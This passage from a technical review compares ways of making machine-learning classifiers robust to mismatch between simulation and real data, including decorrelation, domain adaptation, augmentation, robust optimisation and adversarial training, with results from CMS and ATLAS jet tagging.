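Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, compared planing with an adversary on jets that contain two cores of energy:

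| Training method | AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No decorrelation | 0.872 | 409 seconds |
| Planing | 0.778 | 406 seconds |
| Adversary, λ = 50 | 0.807 | 49,429 seconds |

Training with the adversary took almost 14 hours per run, even with graphics processors, compared with about 7 minutes for planing. It also needs a separate run for each value of λ the user wants to try. Both methods lowered the AUC because the mass had helped to separate the classes. Bradshaw and colleagues concluded that data preparation methods such as planing balance classification against distortion of the background about as well as methods that need more computation.

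Distance correlation measures dependence directly. Kasieczka and Shih (2020), in *DisCo Fever*, take pairs of events and check whether events with very different masses also tend to have very different scores. They define

d²(m, s) = ⟨|m − m′| |s − s′|⟩ + ⟨|m − m′|⟩⟨|s − s′|⟩ − 2⟨|m − m′| |s − s″|⟩,

where the primes mark independently drawn events and the angle brackets denote averages. The penalty is the normalised version

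R² = d²(m, s) / [d(m, m) d(s, s)],

and the training loss is L_f + λR². R² lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if the mass and the score are independent. An ordinary correlation coefficient would not do, because it can be zero for two variables with a curved relationship.

The method adds only one setting to tune, λ, while the adversary more than doubled the number of settings. But the penalty is computed from averages over pairs of events, so the batches have to be fairly large. Kasieczka and Shih used 2,048 events in each. On simulated W jets, distance correlation matched the adversary's background rejection at equal levels of decorrelation, both for a small network that used ten or so summary quantities and for a larger one that used jet images.

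Moment decomposition, which Kitouni, Nachman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Enhancing searches for resonances with machine learning and moment decomposition*, compares cumulative distributions. Let F_m(s) be the fraction of background events in mass bin m with a score below s, and let F⁰(s) be its average over the mass range. The penalty is

Σ_m ∫ |F_m(s) − F⁰(s)|² ds,

which is zero when the score distribution is the same in every bin. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to the batch size, and the extra memory grows with the batch size times the number of bins. Small batches estimate F_m poorly, so Kitouni and colleagues trained with 10–20% of the training data at a time. They found that the adversary did slightly better than either penalty at pure decorrelation but was much harder to train.

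The main advantage of moment decomposition is that a user can relax it. Replacing F⁰(s) with a straight line or a parabola in m lets the score depend on mass, but only smoothly, which is enough for a bump search. Kitouni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two kinds of background, one concentrated at low masses and the other at high masses. The high-mass kind is easy to reject, but a fully decorrelated classifier has to accept both kinds at the same rate, because rejecting only one would tilt the mass distribution. Allowing a linear dependence removed this restriction. On simulated W jets, the relaxed versions improved the expected sensitivity by roughly 5% over the adversary and by 10–20% over the other decorrelation methods. The relaxation is less useful for an unknown calibration error, since a score that depends linearly on the energy scale still changes when the scale does.

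If the shifted variable is measured for every event, a user can also leave the classifier unchanged and vary the threshold with that variable. *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted H→bb̅ decays* (2019) compared an adversary, reweighting and a threshold that depends on the jet mass, and found that the threshold was the most robust and performed best. But this does not work for a nuisance parameter, because the user does not know the value of z.

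### The cost in the two-feature example

In the two-feature example, the drift δ moves only x₁. If a score has the same distribution within each class at every δ, it can therefore separate the classes no better than x₂ alone. The best such classifier ignores x₁ and predicts +1 when x₂ > 0. Its error rate is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, at every δ.

| Shift δ | Error with both features | Error with x₂ only |
|---|---|---|
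| 0 | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 12.8% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 25.1% | 15.9% |

Making the output independent of the shift doubles the error when there is no drift and is still worse than no protection at δ = 1. It becomes better at about δ = 1.3. If δ varied between data sets as a Gaussian centred on 0, the unprotected classifier would have the lower average error if the standard deviation of δ were below √2, or about 1.4. The random scatter of x₁ within a class is 1, so decorrelation helps here only if the calibration uncertainty is larger than the scatter in a single reading of x₁.

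The error rises this much because x₁ remains informative after the drift, but the pivot condition forbids using it. Louppe and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with z as an extra input is statistically more powerful, though harder to build and calibrate. Decorrelation raises the error less when the feature that shifts adds little information to the others. For example, if x₁ had class means of only ±0.2, dropping it would raise the error at δ = 0 from 15.4% to 15.9%.

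### Aligning simulation with unlabelled data

All of these methods need training data made at known values of z. When nobody can simulate the difference between simulation and reality, a user may still have plenty of unlabeled real data. A domain-adversarial network uses this data by letting z be the domain, simulated or real. Its encoder turns each input into a list of internal features, called a representation. One part of the network uses the representation to predict the label, and a second part, the critic, uses it to predict the domain.

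Training lowers the label loss on simulated examples, which have labels, and the critic's loss on examples from both domains. The algorithm reverses the sign of the critic's gradient and multiplies it by λ before passing it to the encoder. The same step that improves the critic therefore pushes the encoder to make the domains harder to distinguish. Because the critic uses no class labels, the method works with unlabeled real data, but it can enforce only the pooled form of the pivot condition.

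Training reduces two terms of the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the source error and the distance between the domains, which seems to justify the method. However, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that aligning the domains can raise another term, the smallest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both domains.

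In their counterexample, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the positives are those above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the positives are those below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" makes no errors in either domain. If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, the domains align perfectly, both uniform between 0 and 1. But the source positives now lie above ½ and the target positives below it. At every point, any rule is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and a classifier with no errors on the source gets every target example wrong.

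Alignment can fail even when the classes are equally common in both domains, as they are in this example. If the proportions differ, perfect alignment makes errors unavoidable, however well the original features separated the classes. Suppose 50% of source examples and 70% of target examples are positive. After alignment, any classifier predicts the same share q of positives in both domains. Its error rate is at least |q − 50%| in the source and at least |q − 70%| in the target, so the two rates add up to at least 20 percentage points.

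Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers partial alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½(d_Y − d_R)².

Here d_Y is the distance between the label distributions of the two domains and d_R is the distance between the distributions of their representations, both measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_R. Better alignment lowers d_R, which raises the minimum total error. The numerical guarantee is weak. With 50% and 70% positives and perfect alignment, the formula gives a minimum of only 1.5 points, compared with 20 from the direct argument. If the class proportions are equal, the formula gives 0, even in the counterexample, where the total error is 100%. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain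 Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) derives another lower bound that covers this case.

Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on transfers between three collections of digit images, which contain the digits in different proportions. In four transfers, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy on the source kept rising. The decline fits the theory. However, the collections also differ in how the digits look, so a mismatch of the kind in the counterexample could have contributed. A user without target labels would not see the decline or know when to stop training.

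### When the label distribution is the measurement

Physics experiments often set out to measure the distribution of the labels. Kharuk studied this case with a simulated detector for air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere. The task is regression, so the network predicts each shower's energy instead of a class. The goal is to measure the energy spectrum, the distribution of energies over all showers.

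The toy detector has nine stations in a square grid, 1,500 metres apart. Each station records a pulse of 64 samples, and the total signal falls with distance from the shower's axis. Energies are on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. The network learned to predict energy by training on 40,000 labelled simulated showers, spread evenly over this range. For the alignment it also used 30,000 unlabelled "real" showers and another 30,000 simulated ones, whose energy spectrum represented the experimenter's guess at the real spectrum.

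Kharuk could switch on three differences between the simulated and the "real" showers: the pulse shape, the rate at which the signal falls with distance, and the energy spectrum. The table gives the error of the reconstructed spectrum as a Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predicted energies would have to move to match the true spectrum. Without any of these differences, the error is about 0.003.

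| Difference between the domains | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial network |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Fall of signal with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy spectrum only | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Fall of signal and energy spectrum | 0.143 | 0.14 at best |

Alignment removed most of the error when the spectra matched. When only the spectra differed, the network needed no correction, and alignment biased the result towards the simulated spectrum. This bias was small at λ = 0.05, because simulated and real showers of the same energy still looked alike and training on the labelled simulation kept the predictions from changing much. Training collapsed at λ = 0.15 and above.

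When both kinds of difference were present, real showers looked different from simulated ones, so the labelled simulation no longer constrained their predicted energies. The network could shift those predictions without raising its loss on the simulation. The adapted network stretched the range of energies, which the unadapted one had compressed, and its error was just as large.

Kharuk's remedy is to reweight the simulated showers used for the alignment so that their spectrum matches the real one. The critic can then no longer use the spectrum to tell the domains apart. Since the real spectrum is unknown, the method estimates it from the network's own predictions. After each pass through the data, it sorts the predicted energies into ten bins and gives the simulated showers in bin b the weight

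w_b = (share of real showers in bin b) / (share of simulated showers in bin b).

When both the signal fall and the spectrum differed, the benefit of reweighting depended on how accurate the experimenter's guess was. With a correct guess, the standard method had errors of 0.008 to 0.030, compared with about 0.05 for the reweighted method. When the mean of the guessed spectrum was 0.3 too high, the standard method's error rose to between 0.09 and 0.29, while the reweighted method's error stayed between 0.03 and 0.09.

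Because the weights come from predictions that may be biased, the method can reinforce its own errors. If the network overestimates the energies of real showers, high-energy simulated showers receive too much weight, which encourages further overestimation. In the hardest test, with all three differences present, the error reached about 0.12, compared with about 0.07 without adaptation. In a similar case with a poor initial guess, a few rounds of retraining, each using the predicted spectrum as the new guess, reduced the error from 0.113 to 0.045. In a milder case, retraining this way raised the error slightly, from 0.055 to 0.062.

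In a real experiment the true spectrum is unknown, so it can't be used to choose λ. The critic's loss does not help, because it settled at the value for pure guessing whether or not adaptation had succeeded. The similarity of the representations does not help either. After adaptation had successfully corrected for the fall of signal with distance, a newly trained linear classifier could tell the domains apart with 94% accuracy, up from 83% without adaptation. The encoder had to measure the fall to correct for it, so its representation revealed the domain.

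Kharuk therefore proposes a selection rule that needs no real labels:

1. Train a network to compress and reconstruct simulated showers, then apply it to real ones. Adapt only if the reconstruction error is much larger on the real showers. The ratio was 1.0 when only the spectrum differed and about 20 for each of the other two differences.
2. Discard a value of λ if, in more than 30% of its training runs, the energy error on labelled simulation exceeds three times that of the unadapted network.
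3. Train several networks with different random starting weights at each remaining λ and compare their predicted spectra. As λ grows from zero, the disagreement first rises to a peak, then falls to a minimum, then rises again. Choose the λ at that minimum.

In every case Kharuk studied, the chosen setting had an error within 25% of the best achievable. The restriction to values beyond the peak is essential, because networks trained with a λ near zero also agree with each other, but on the biased spectrum of the unadapted network. Agreement between runs shows only that random variation in training is small, and the runs can still share a bias. Kharuk developed and tested the rule on the same toy detector, so its reliability is still unknown on real data, where the disagreement may not follow such a clear pattern.

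## Training on shifted data, for the average case and for the worst case

Decorrelation requires the classifier's score not to depend on the shift, even when the shifted feature still helps to tell the classes apart. Augmentation uses the same simulated shifts but only requires the classifier to label the shifted examples correctly on average over the shifts in the training set. Worst-case methods train for the most damaging shift instead of the average.

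### Augmentation and the averaged likelihood ratio

The user chooses a distribution p(z) for the nuisance parameter z, applies shifts drawn from p(z) to copies of the training examples, and trains the classifier on the pooled copies with the ordinary loss. The classifier receives the shifted inputs and their labels but not the value of z.

The derivation of the ideal score is the same as for nominal data, except that an average over p(z), written in angle brackets, replaces each class's density:

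s(x) = ⟨p(x|z, S)⟩ / (⟨p(x|z, S)⟩ + ⟨p(x|z, B)⟩).

The score depends on x only through the ratio of the two averages. If r(x, z) = p(x|z, S)/p(x|z, B) is the likelihood ratio at one value of z, the ratio of averages equals

∫ r(x, z) p(z|x, B) dz.

This is an average of the individual ratios, with the most weight on values of z that make a background example at x likely. If the ratio varies with z, the average is a compromise. Ghosh and colleagues accordingly say that an augmented classifier learns the average response rather than the optimal one.

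In the two-feature example, suppose the drift δ in the training data follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of x₁ within each class rises from 1 to 2, one unit from the ordinary scatter and one from the drift. The ideal score becomes

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x₁ + 2x₂))),

so x₁ has half the weight of x₂. The error rate is 9.0% at δ = 0, 11.1% at δ = 1 and 17.0% at δ = 2. A classifier that knew δ would have an error of 7.9% in all three cases, so the augmented classifier is not the best one at any δ, including zero. It is the best on average. Over the assumed distribution of δ its mean error is 11.0%, compared with 12.4% for the classifier trained at δ = 0 and 15.9% for the one that ignores x₁.

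A sensor with extra random noise of variance 1 would have produced the same distribution of training examples. The augmented classifier therefore treats a drift common to the whole data set as independent noise in each reading. It does not use the fact that all examples share one δ, which a large unlabelled sample could reveal.

The strength of the protection depends on p(z). If δ has standard deviation τ in the training data, the weight of x₁ relative to x₂ is 1/(1 + τ²). This is 0.99 when τ = 0.1, so augmentation hardly changes the classifier, and 0.1 when τ = 3, so the classifier barely uses x₁. Sometimes augmentation has no effect on the decision boundary. In the rotating example of Ghosh and colleagues, training on angles spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees gives, by symmetry, the same boundary as training at 45 degrees alone.

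The simulated values of z must also cover the whole range. Physicists often simulate only a few values, and a flexible classifier can learn to rely on the absence of values in between. Suppose half of the training data have δ = −2 and half have δ = +2. Readings of x₁ then cluster around −1 and 3 in class +1, and around −3 and 1 in class −1. A reading of x₁ = 1 now favors class −1 by 3.7 to 1, even though it is the typical reading of class +1 when there is no drift. The ideal classifier for these data has an error of 10.8% at either training value but 22.4% at δ = 0, almost three times the error of a classifier trained without augmentation. Adding intermediate values of δ to the training data removes this problem.

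### Minimising the worst error

A user who trusts a range for z more than any distribution over it can minimise the largest error in that range. In the two-feature example, suppose the range is |δ| ≤ 2 and the classifier is limited to straight-line rules, which predict +1 when wx₁ + x₂ > 0. (A curved boundary could do better.) For any positive w, the error grows with the size of the drift, so the worst cases are δ = −2 and δ = +2. The error in these cases is lowest when w ≈ 0.19.

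| Training | Weights of x₁ and x₂ | Error at δ = 0 | Error at δ = 1 | Error at δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal data only | 1, 1 | 7.9% | 12.8% | 25.1% |
| Augmentation, δ from N(0, 1) | 0.5, 1 | 9.0% | 11.1% | 17.0% |
| Worst case over \|δ\| ≤ 2 | 0.19, 1 | 12.1% | 12.5% | 13.7% |
| Output independent of δ | 0, 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Worst-case training is therefore not the same as independence. The worst-case rule still uses x₁, and its error varies with δ, but it has a lower error than the independent rule throughout the range. The independent rule becomes better only beyond about δ = 3.1. For any finite range, some small positive weight on x₁ lowers the worst error below 15.9%. The best weight shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the range, so the worst-case rule approaches the independent rule as the range grows without limit.

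Protecting against the worst case raises the average error if large drifts are rare. If δ follows a Gaussian with variance 1, the worst-case rule has an average error of 12.5%, slightly more than the unprotected classifier's 12.4%. Augmentation would produce the same weights if δ were drawn with a standard deviation of about 2.1 instead of 1. Minimising the worst case therefore amounts to augmentation with a distribution of shifts wider than the real one.

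### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation generalises this idea. The user specifies a set U of distributions that the classifier may meet, and training solves

min over f of max over P in U of E_P[loss(f(x), y)],

where E_P is the average under P. The choice of U matters more than the rest of the method. One common choice is every reweighting of the training data within a limited distance of the original. Such a set contains changes in how common the existing kinds of example are, but no readings that the training data lack, so it offers little protection against a new scanner or a drift beyond the training range.

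The group version divides the training data into groups g, such as hospitals, simulators or values of z. If L_g(f) is the average loss in group g, the objective is

min over f of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(f),

where the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average is largest when all the weight lies on the worst group, so this is the same as minimising the worst group's loss. The weights are useful because they can change gradually during training:

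1. Compute each group's loss, multiply its weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant η sets the speed of the change.
2. Update the classifier to lower Σ_g q_g L_g with the new weights.

Suppose there are three groups with δ = −2, 0 and 2, equal initial weights and η = 1, and for simplicity the loss is the error rate. The nominal classifier has errors of 25.1%, 7.9% and 25.1%. If these stayed constant for ten rounds, the weight of the middle group would fall from 33% to 8%. In real training the errors change. If a flexible classifier began to exploit the gap between −2 and 2, the middle group's error would rise and its weight would recover.

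Augmentation fixes the group weights, while group-robust training searches for the weights that are hardest for the classifier. With a flexible enough classifier and cross-entropy loss, the solution is again an averaged likelihood ratio, but the average uses the least favourable distribution over the groups.

A group can also have a high loss because its examples are hard for any classifier. If one hospital's scans are so blurred that no classifier gets more than 70% of them right, that hospital's weight will keep growing, and the classifier will lose accuracy on other hospitals' scans in exchange for tiny improvements on the blurred ones. One remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that a classifier trained for that group alone can reach. This makes no difference in the two-feature example, because the lowest achievable error is 7.9% at every δ.

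Weighting the groups' losses has almost no influence on the result when a network is large enough to memorise its training set. Such a network brings the loss of every group close to zero, including the worst group, so the weights multiply numbers near zero. For example, if a line can separate the training classes, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the boundary with the widest margin, whatever fixed positive weights the examples have. Losses can still differ greatly between groups on new data, because the network may have memorised the few examples of a small group without learning a rule that works for it.

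Group weights matter only if something keeps the training loss above zero, such as a strong penalty on large network weights or stopping the training early. Training then involves a tradeoff between the groups' losses, and the q_g determine the balance. The user can choose the penalty or the stopping time by the worst group's error on held-out data, which requires knowing the groups in that data too. Memorisation is much less of a concern when the classes overlap and a simulator can supply fresh examples at every z than it is for a hospital data set with a few thousand scans.

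### Generic augmentation for images

Both methods need examples of the shift. For photographs, nobody can list every kind of fog, lens or compression the classifier will encounter, so generic augmentation applies varied distortions in the hope that robustness carries over to others. Robustness does not always carry over, and networks trained on one type of blur or noise tend to memorise that type and fail on other types.

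AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues from 2019, tries to prevent this memorisation by varying the distortions randomly. It builds a new version of an image as follows:

1. Create three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels, with random strength where the operation allows it.
2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results pixel by pixel with random weights that add up to 1.
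3. Mix this average with the original image in a random proportion.

Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Averaging several short chains with the original adds variety while keeping the content visible. Each training step uses the original image and two such mixtures. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's predicted class probabilities for the three versions and M is their average, the loss is

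L(p₀, y) + (λ/3)[KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term trains the classifier to predict the correct label on the original image only. The second, called the consistency loss, is zero when all three predictions agree. It resembles a pivot condition for individual images, but it is a penalty with finite weight and applies to artificial distortions, not to the shift the user will face.

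The main test used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes. The corrupted versions of the test sets contain 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations such as brightness and contrast changes from the training procedure because they overlap with the test corruptions. The table gives error rates averaged over four network designs.

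| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 55.6% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 5.2% | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| AutoAugment (tuned set of operations) | 5.0% | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 38.3% |

AugMix more than halved the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images without raising the error on clean ones. It also reduced the average calibration error on the corrupted images from 23.0% to 8.5%. Most of the gain came from the variety of operations. For one network, applying one random chain of operations per image lowered the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and using both gave 11.2%.

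On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, the improvement was smaller. The usual measure there divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early image network, and averages over the 15 types. AugMix lowered this average from 80.6% to 68.4%. The gains ranged from 21 points for reduced contrast to 7 for changed brightness. The best generic method also depended on the corruption, since AutoAugment did better than AugMix on fog, brightness and pixelation, the last by 12 points.

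These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Image models have become much larger since 2019, and their errors on corrupted images have fallen well below those in the table. Many of these models are also trained on vast collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. The benchmark no longer measures how robust such models are to corruptions absent from training.

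### When the augmentation misses the real shift

Augmenting for the wrong shift can increase the error. Suppose the user of the two-feature classifier expects x₁ to drift and trains with weights of 0.5 on x₁ and 1 on x₂, but x₂ drifts by 1 instead. The error is 17.0%, compared with 12.8% without augmentation, because the classifier now relies more on x₂, the faulty sensor.

*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) studied a less artificial mismatch on SPEED+, a benchmark of images of a satellite. The task is pose estimation rather than classification, so the network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from one image. The training set was 28,000 computer-generated images. The test images were photographs of a physical model, 6,740 under diffuse light ("lightbox") and 2,791 under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight ("sunlamp"). The distribution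 of the satellite's distance from the camera matches across all three domains, so the images differ mainly in appearance. The renderer does not reproduce the bright reflections, hard shadows and overexposed pixels of the real photographs.

Dolgov's augmentation changed brightness and contrast, added blur, noise and a soft patch of glare, and erased small regions. He used it in training two versions of a network that had already learned from ordinary photographs. In the first, he trained only a small new output network and froze the image-processing layers. In the second, he also trained the last stage of those layers. The table gives the average rotation error in radians over three training runs. Random guessing gives about 2.21 radians, or 126 degrees.

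| Image layers | Augmentation | Synthetic | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 1.04 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| Frozen | Yes | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| Last stage trained | No | 0.32 | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| Last stage trained | Yes | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.47 |

When the last stage was trained, augmentation lowered the lightbox error in every run, by 0.17 to 0.19 radians. On the sunlamp images it changed the error by +0.12, −0.27 and −0.05 radians, so the three runs do not establish a benefit. Dolgov's explanation is that the augmentation imitates gradual changes in diffuse light but not the sharp highlights of a direct beam. The distribution of pixel brightness in the augmented images was indeed closer to that of the lightbox photographs (total variation distance 0.63) than to that of the sunlamp photographs (0.80).

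Dolgov concludes that augmentation of this kind helps where it brackets the real domain, meaning that the real images fall within the range of the artificial variations. His results support a weaker claim. By his own measurements, the augmented images bracketed neither domain, yet the error fell on the lightbox images, which they came closer to bracketing. This pattern held only when the last stage was trained; with frozen layers, the sunlamp error improved more. Removing the blur, noise and glare did not clearly help on sunlamp images, and repeating one run on different hardware changed its sunlamp error by 0.14 radians, as much as the effects in question.

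The network's uncertainty estimates failed more clearly than its accuracy. Dolgov calibrated error ranges to contain 90% of rotation errors on synthetic images. For the network with the trained last stage and no augmentation, these ranges contained only 21–27% of the errors on lightbox images and 9–13% on sunlamp images. Augmentation raised these shares to 33–38% and 13–15%, but checking the ranges on synthetic images alone would not have revealed the problem.

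### Adversarial training within input uncertainties

Adversarial training looks for the worst case separately for each example. Despite the similar name, it has no second network that guesses z. If calibration shows that feature i is accurate to within σᵢ, the objective is

min over f of E[max over |Δᵢ| ≤ σᵢ of loss(f(x + Δ), y)].

The inner maximum finds the most damaging change Δ that the measured uncertainties allow, and the outer minimum trains the classifier on the changed example. An exact search is too slow, so a common approximation, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

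x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ loss).

Training for the worst case computes whether increasing each feature would raise or lower the loss, then moves every feature by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises it. It repeats this for every batch because the most damaging direction changes as the classifier learns.

Training against attacks on individual examples protects against more than a systematic shift can do. A drift moves all examples the same way, but an attack can move class +1 down and class −1 up at the same time. In the two-feature example, a drift of 1 in x₁ raises the nominal classifier's error to 12.8%, and individual attacks of size 1 raise it to 24.0%. The best straight-line rule against attacks of size ε on x₁ has weights 1 − ε and 1, so at ε = 1 it ignores x₁ and has an error of 15.9%. The best rule against a common drift of up to 1 keeps a weight of about 0.48 on x₁, and its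 worst error is 11.1%. Setting ε equal to the calibration uncertainty is therefore too cautious if the calibration error is common to all examples. Setting ε to half the uncertainty gives weights of 0.5 and 1, the same as augmentation with a standard deviation of 1.

Stein, Coubez and colleagues applied the method to flavour tagging in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (2022). Flavour tagging identifies whether a jet came from a bottom quark (b jet), a charm quark (c jet), or a lighter quark or gluon (light jet). They used 11.5 million simulated jets and a network with 184 inputs, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The attacks during training used ε = 0.01 for every feature, so ε did not reflect each feature's measured uncertainty. Stein and colleagues instead checked that even attacks with ε = 0.05 changed the input distributions by less than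 the typical 10–20% disagreement between simulation and real data.

Attacks of that larger size still considerably lowered the ordinary network's AUC for separating b jets from light jets, from 0.946 to 0.883. With the threshold set to accept 1% of light jets, the network found 60% of b jets instead of 73%. Longer training improved its performance on clean jets but made it more vulnerable to attacks.

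The ordinary and adversarially trained networks both had an AUC of 0.946 on clean jets. For separating c jets from light jets, their clean AUCs were 0.759 and 0.757. An attack lowered performance on this task by 21% for the ordinary network and by 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training reduced clean performance much less here than in the CIFAR tests, where it tripled the clean error.

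Most of this evidence comes from attacks of the kind used in training, but real simulation errors do not follow the gradient of a network's loss. The attacks also changed basic measurements without recalculating the summary quantities that depend on them, producing combinations of inputs that a real miscalibration would not. *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS* (Stein, 2022), presented at a workshop, reports results more relevant to systematic shifts, including simulated tests that moved all inputs up together or all down together. The adversarially trained network was more robust in both.

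Stein also reported a test on real collisions from CMS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC. The test compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of DeepJet, which was then a standard CMS tagger. It measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the score distributions in real and simulated data, for three scores in each of three samples rich in light, c or b jets. Adversarial training reduced the divergence in seven of the nine cases. For two of the scores in the light-jet sample, the divergence was about a sixth of its value with ordinary training.

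Close agreement between simulation and real data, like a stable score, is weak evidence of good tagging, and agreement can even be poorer when tagging is better. In the charm sample, the score that separates c jets from b jets agreed less well after adversarial training, because the network recognised c jets better in real data than in simulation. Stein called the assumption that simulation errors follow the steepest gradient "totally arbitrary and unlikely", and suggested a separate attack size for each jet flavour.

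### Attacks on correlations

A simulation may reproduce each feature's distribution well and still get the relationships between features wrong. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for this case. The attack picks a random subset of an example's features and replaces each value with a random draw from that feature's overall distribution. It repeats this until the classifier's prediction changes, up to 100 times. This weakens or removes the correlations between the replaced features while hardly changing the distribution of each feature.

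Flek and colleagues tested the attack as a form of augmentation on six tasks: two from particle physics, and one each on handwritten digits, human movement, rainfall and deaths in intensive care. They cut each training set down, doubled what was left by adding attacked examples, and tested on unshifted data. Some settings of the method improved the AUC on four tasks. On the rainfall task and one of the physics tasks, almost every augmentation method they tried made the classifier worse. Those two tasks had the smallest networks and very severe cuts to their training sets, from 93,094 examples to 1,396 and from 200,000 to 1,000.

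The experiment shows that the method can help when data are scarce, but it provides little evidence about shifts, because the test data had none. The method can also add noise to the training labels if the attack replaces every feature in many examples, because those examples keep their original labels but no longer contain any information about them.

### Current practice at CMS and ATLAS

CMS now uses adversarial training in its main offline tagger, which analyses collisions after they are recorded. CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) describes three taggers that use adversarial training: RobustParT and two versions of its successor, UParT. The second version of UParT has 5.7 million parameters, was trained on about 70 million jets, and entered use at the start of data taking in 2024. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction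 and identification with CMS*, a 2026 overview, calls UParT the experiment's best-performing model for b and c jets.

The table gives the percentage of b jets that each CMS tagger finds in simulation when it wrongly accepts 10%, 1% or 0.1% of other jets.

| Tagger | 10% accepted | 1% accepted | 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | 93.6% | 82.8% | 66.7% |
| RobustParT | 90.9% | 81.7% | 68.7% |
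| ParticleNet | 95.2% | 85.8% | 70.6% |
| UParT, version 1 | 95.1% | 85.4% | 71.8% |
| UParT, version 2 | 95.5% | 85.9% | 73.4% |

Adversarially trained taggers can evidently perform well, but the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the taggers also differ in design and training data. Adversarial training also does not remove a tagger's dependence on its training conditions. UParT also estimates jet energies, and CMS attributes the second version's poorer energy resolution to the detector conditions simulated in its training data.

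CMS still corrects its taggers with scale factors measured on real collisions (Sarkar, 2024, *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*). Its trigger, which decides in real time which collisions to keep, uses ParticleNet. CMS trained ParticleNet on simulations that assumed an ideal detector, so it has to monitor the tagger's performance as radiation damage and hardware failures accumulate (*Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger*, 2026).

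ATLAS, the other general-purpose experiment, relies on calibration for its current tagger, GN2. In *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025), the collaboration calls it impractical to correct every badly simulated input, and instead measures how often GN2 accepts each type of jet in real collisions. At a b-jet efficiency of 70%, GN2 rejected c jets 3.5 times as well as its predecessor in real data, and light jets 1.8 times as well. ATLAS also reports no strong dependence on the choice of simulator. It is unclear whether ATLAS perturbs the training inputs as CMS does. According to Giacalone's *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026), the next ATLAS tagger, GN3, was still in development and gains much of its performance by using more kinds of particles and looser selection cuts. Those extra inputs will also need calibration.

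## Telling the classifier how large the shift is

A conditioned classifier takes the nuisance parameter z as an input alongside the measured features x. It can give the best score for each simulated shift, whereas augmentation produces a single score that compromises between them. But z is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the user has to try many values of z in a fit or estimate it from the data.

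### A separate score for each z

The training data are the same as for augmentation, except that each simulated example comes with the value of z that produced it. If the simulation draws z from the same distribution p(z) for signal and background, p(z) multiplies both terms of the loss and does not affect which score is best. The ideal score therefore has the same form as for nominal data, but at each z separately:

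s(x, z) = p(x|z, S) / (p(x|z, S) + p(x|z, B)).

The choice of p(z) therefore matters less than in augmentation, where it becomes part of the score. Here it only determines which values of z have enough examples for the network to learn well.

In the two-feature example, the ideal conditioned score is

s(x, δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x₁ − δ + x₂))).

Given the right δ, this score corrects x₁ for the drift and keeps the error at 7.9%. At δ = 2, worst-case training, the best of the earlier remedies, had an error of 13.7%.

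The network also has to interpolate between the values of z in its training data. This is easy in the two-feature example because δ enters the exponent linearly, but the loss doesn't force a flexible network to learn that linear dependence. Ghosh and colleagues trained on 24 values of the energy scale between 0.7 and 1.4. They joined two sub-networks, one for scales below 1 and one for the rest, so they could train each for as long as necessary.

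### Using the classifier when z is unknown

A fit does not need to know z in advance, because it already tries many values of z. With a conditioned classifier, each trial value brings its own scores:

1. Compute the score of every observed event with the trial z as input, and sort the scores into a histogram.
2. Do the same for signal and background events simulated at that z.
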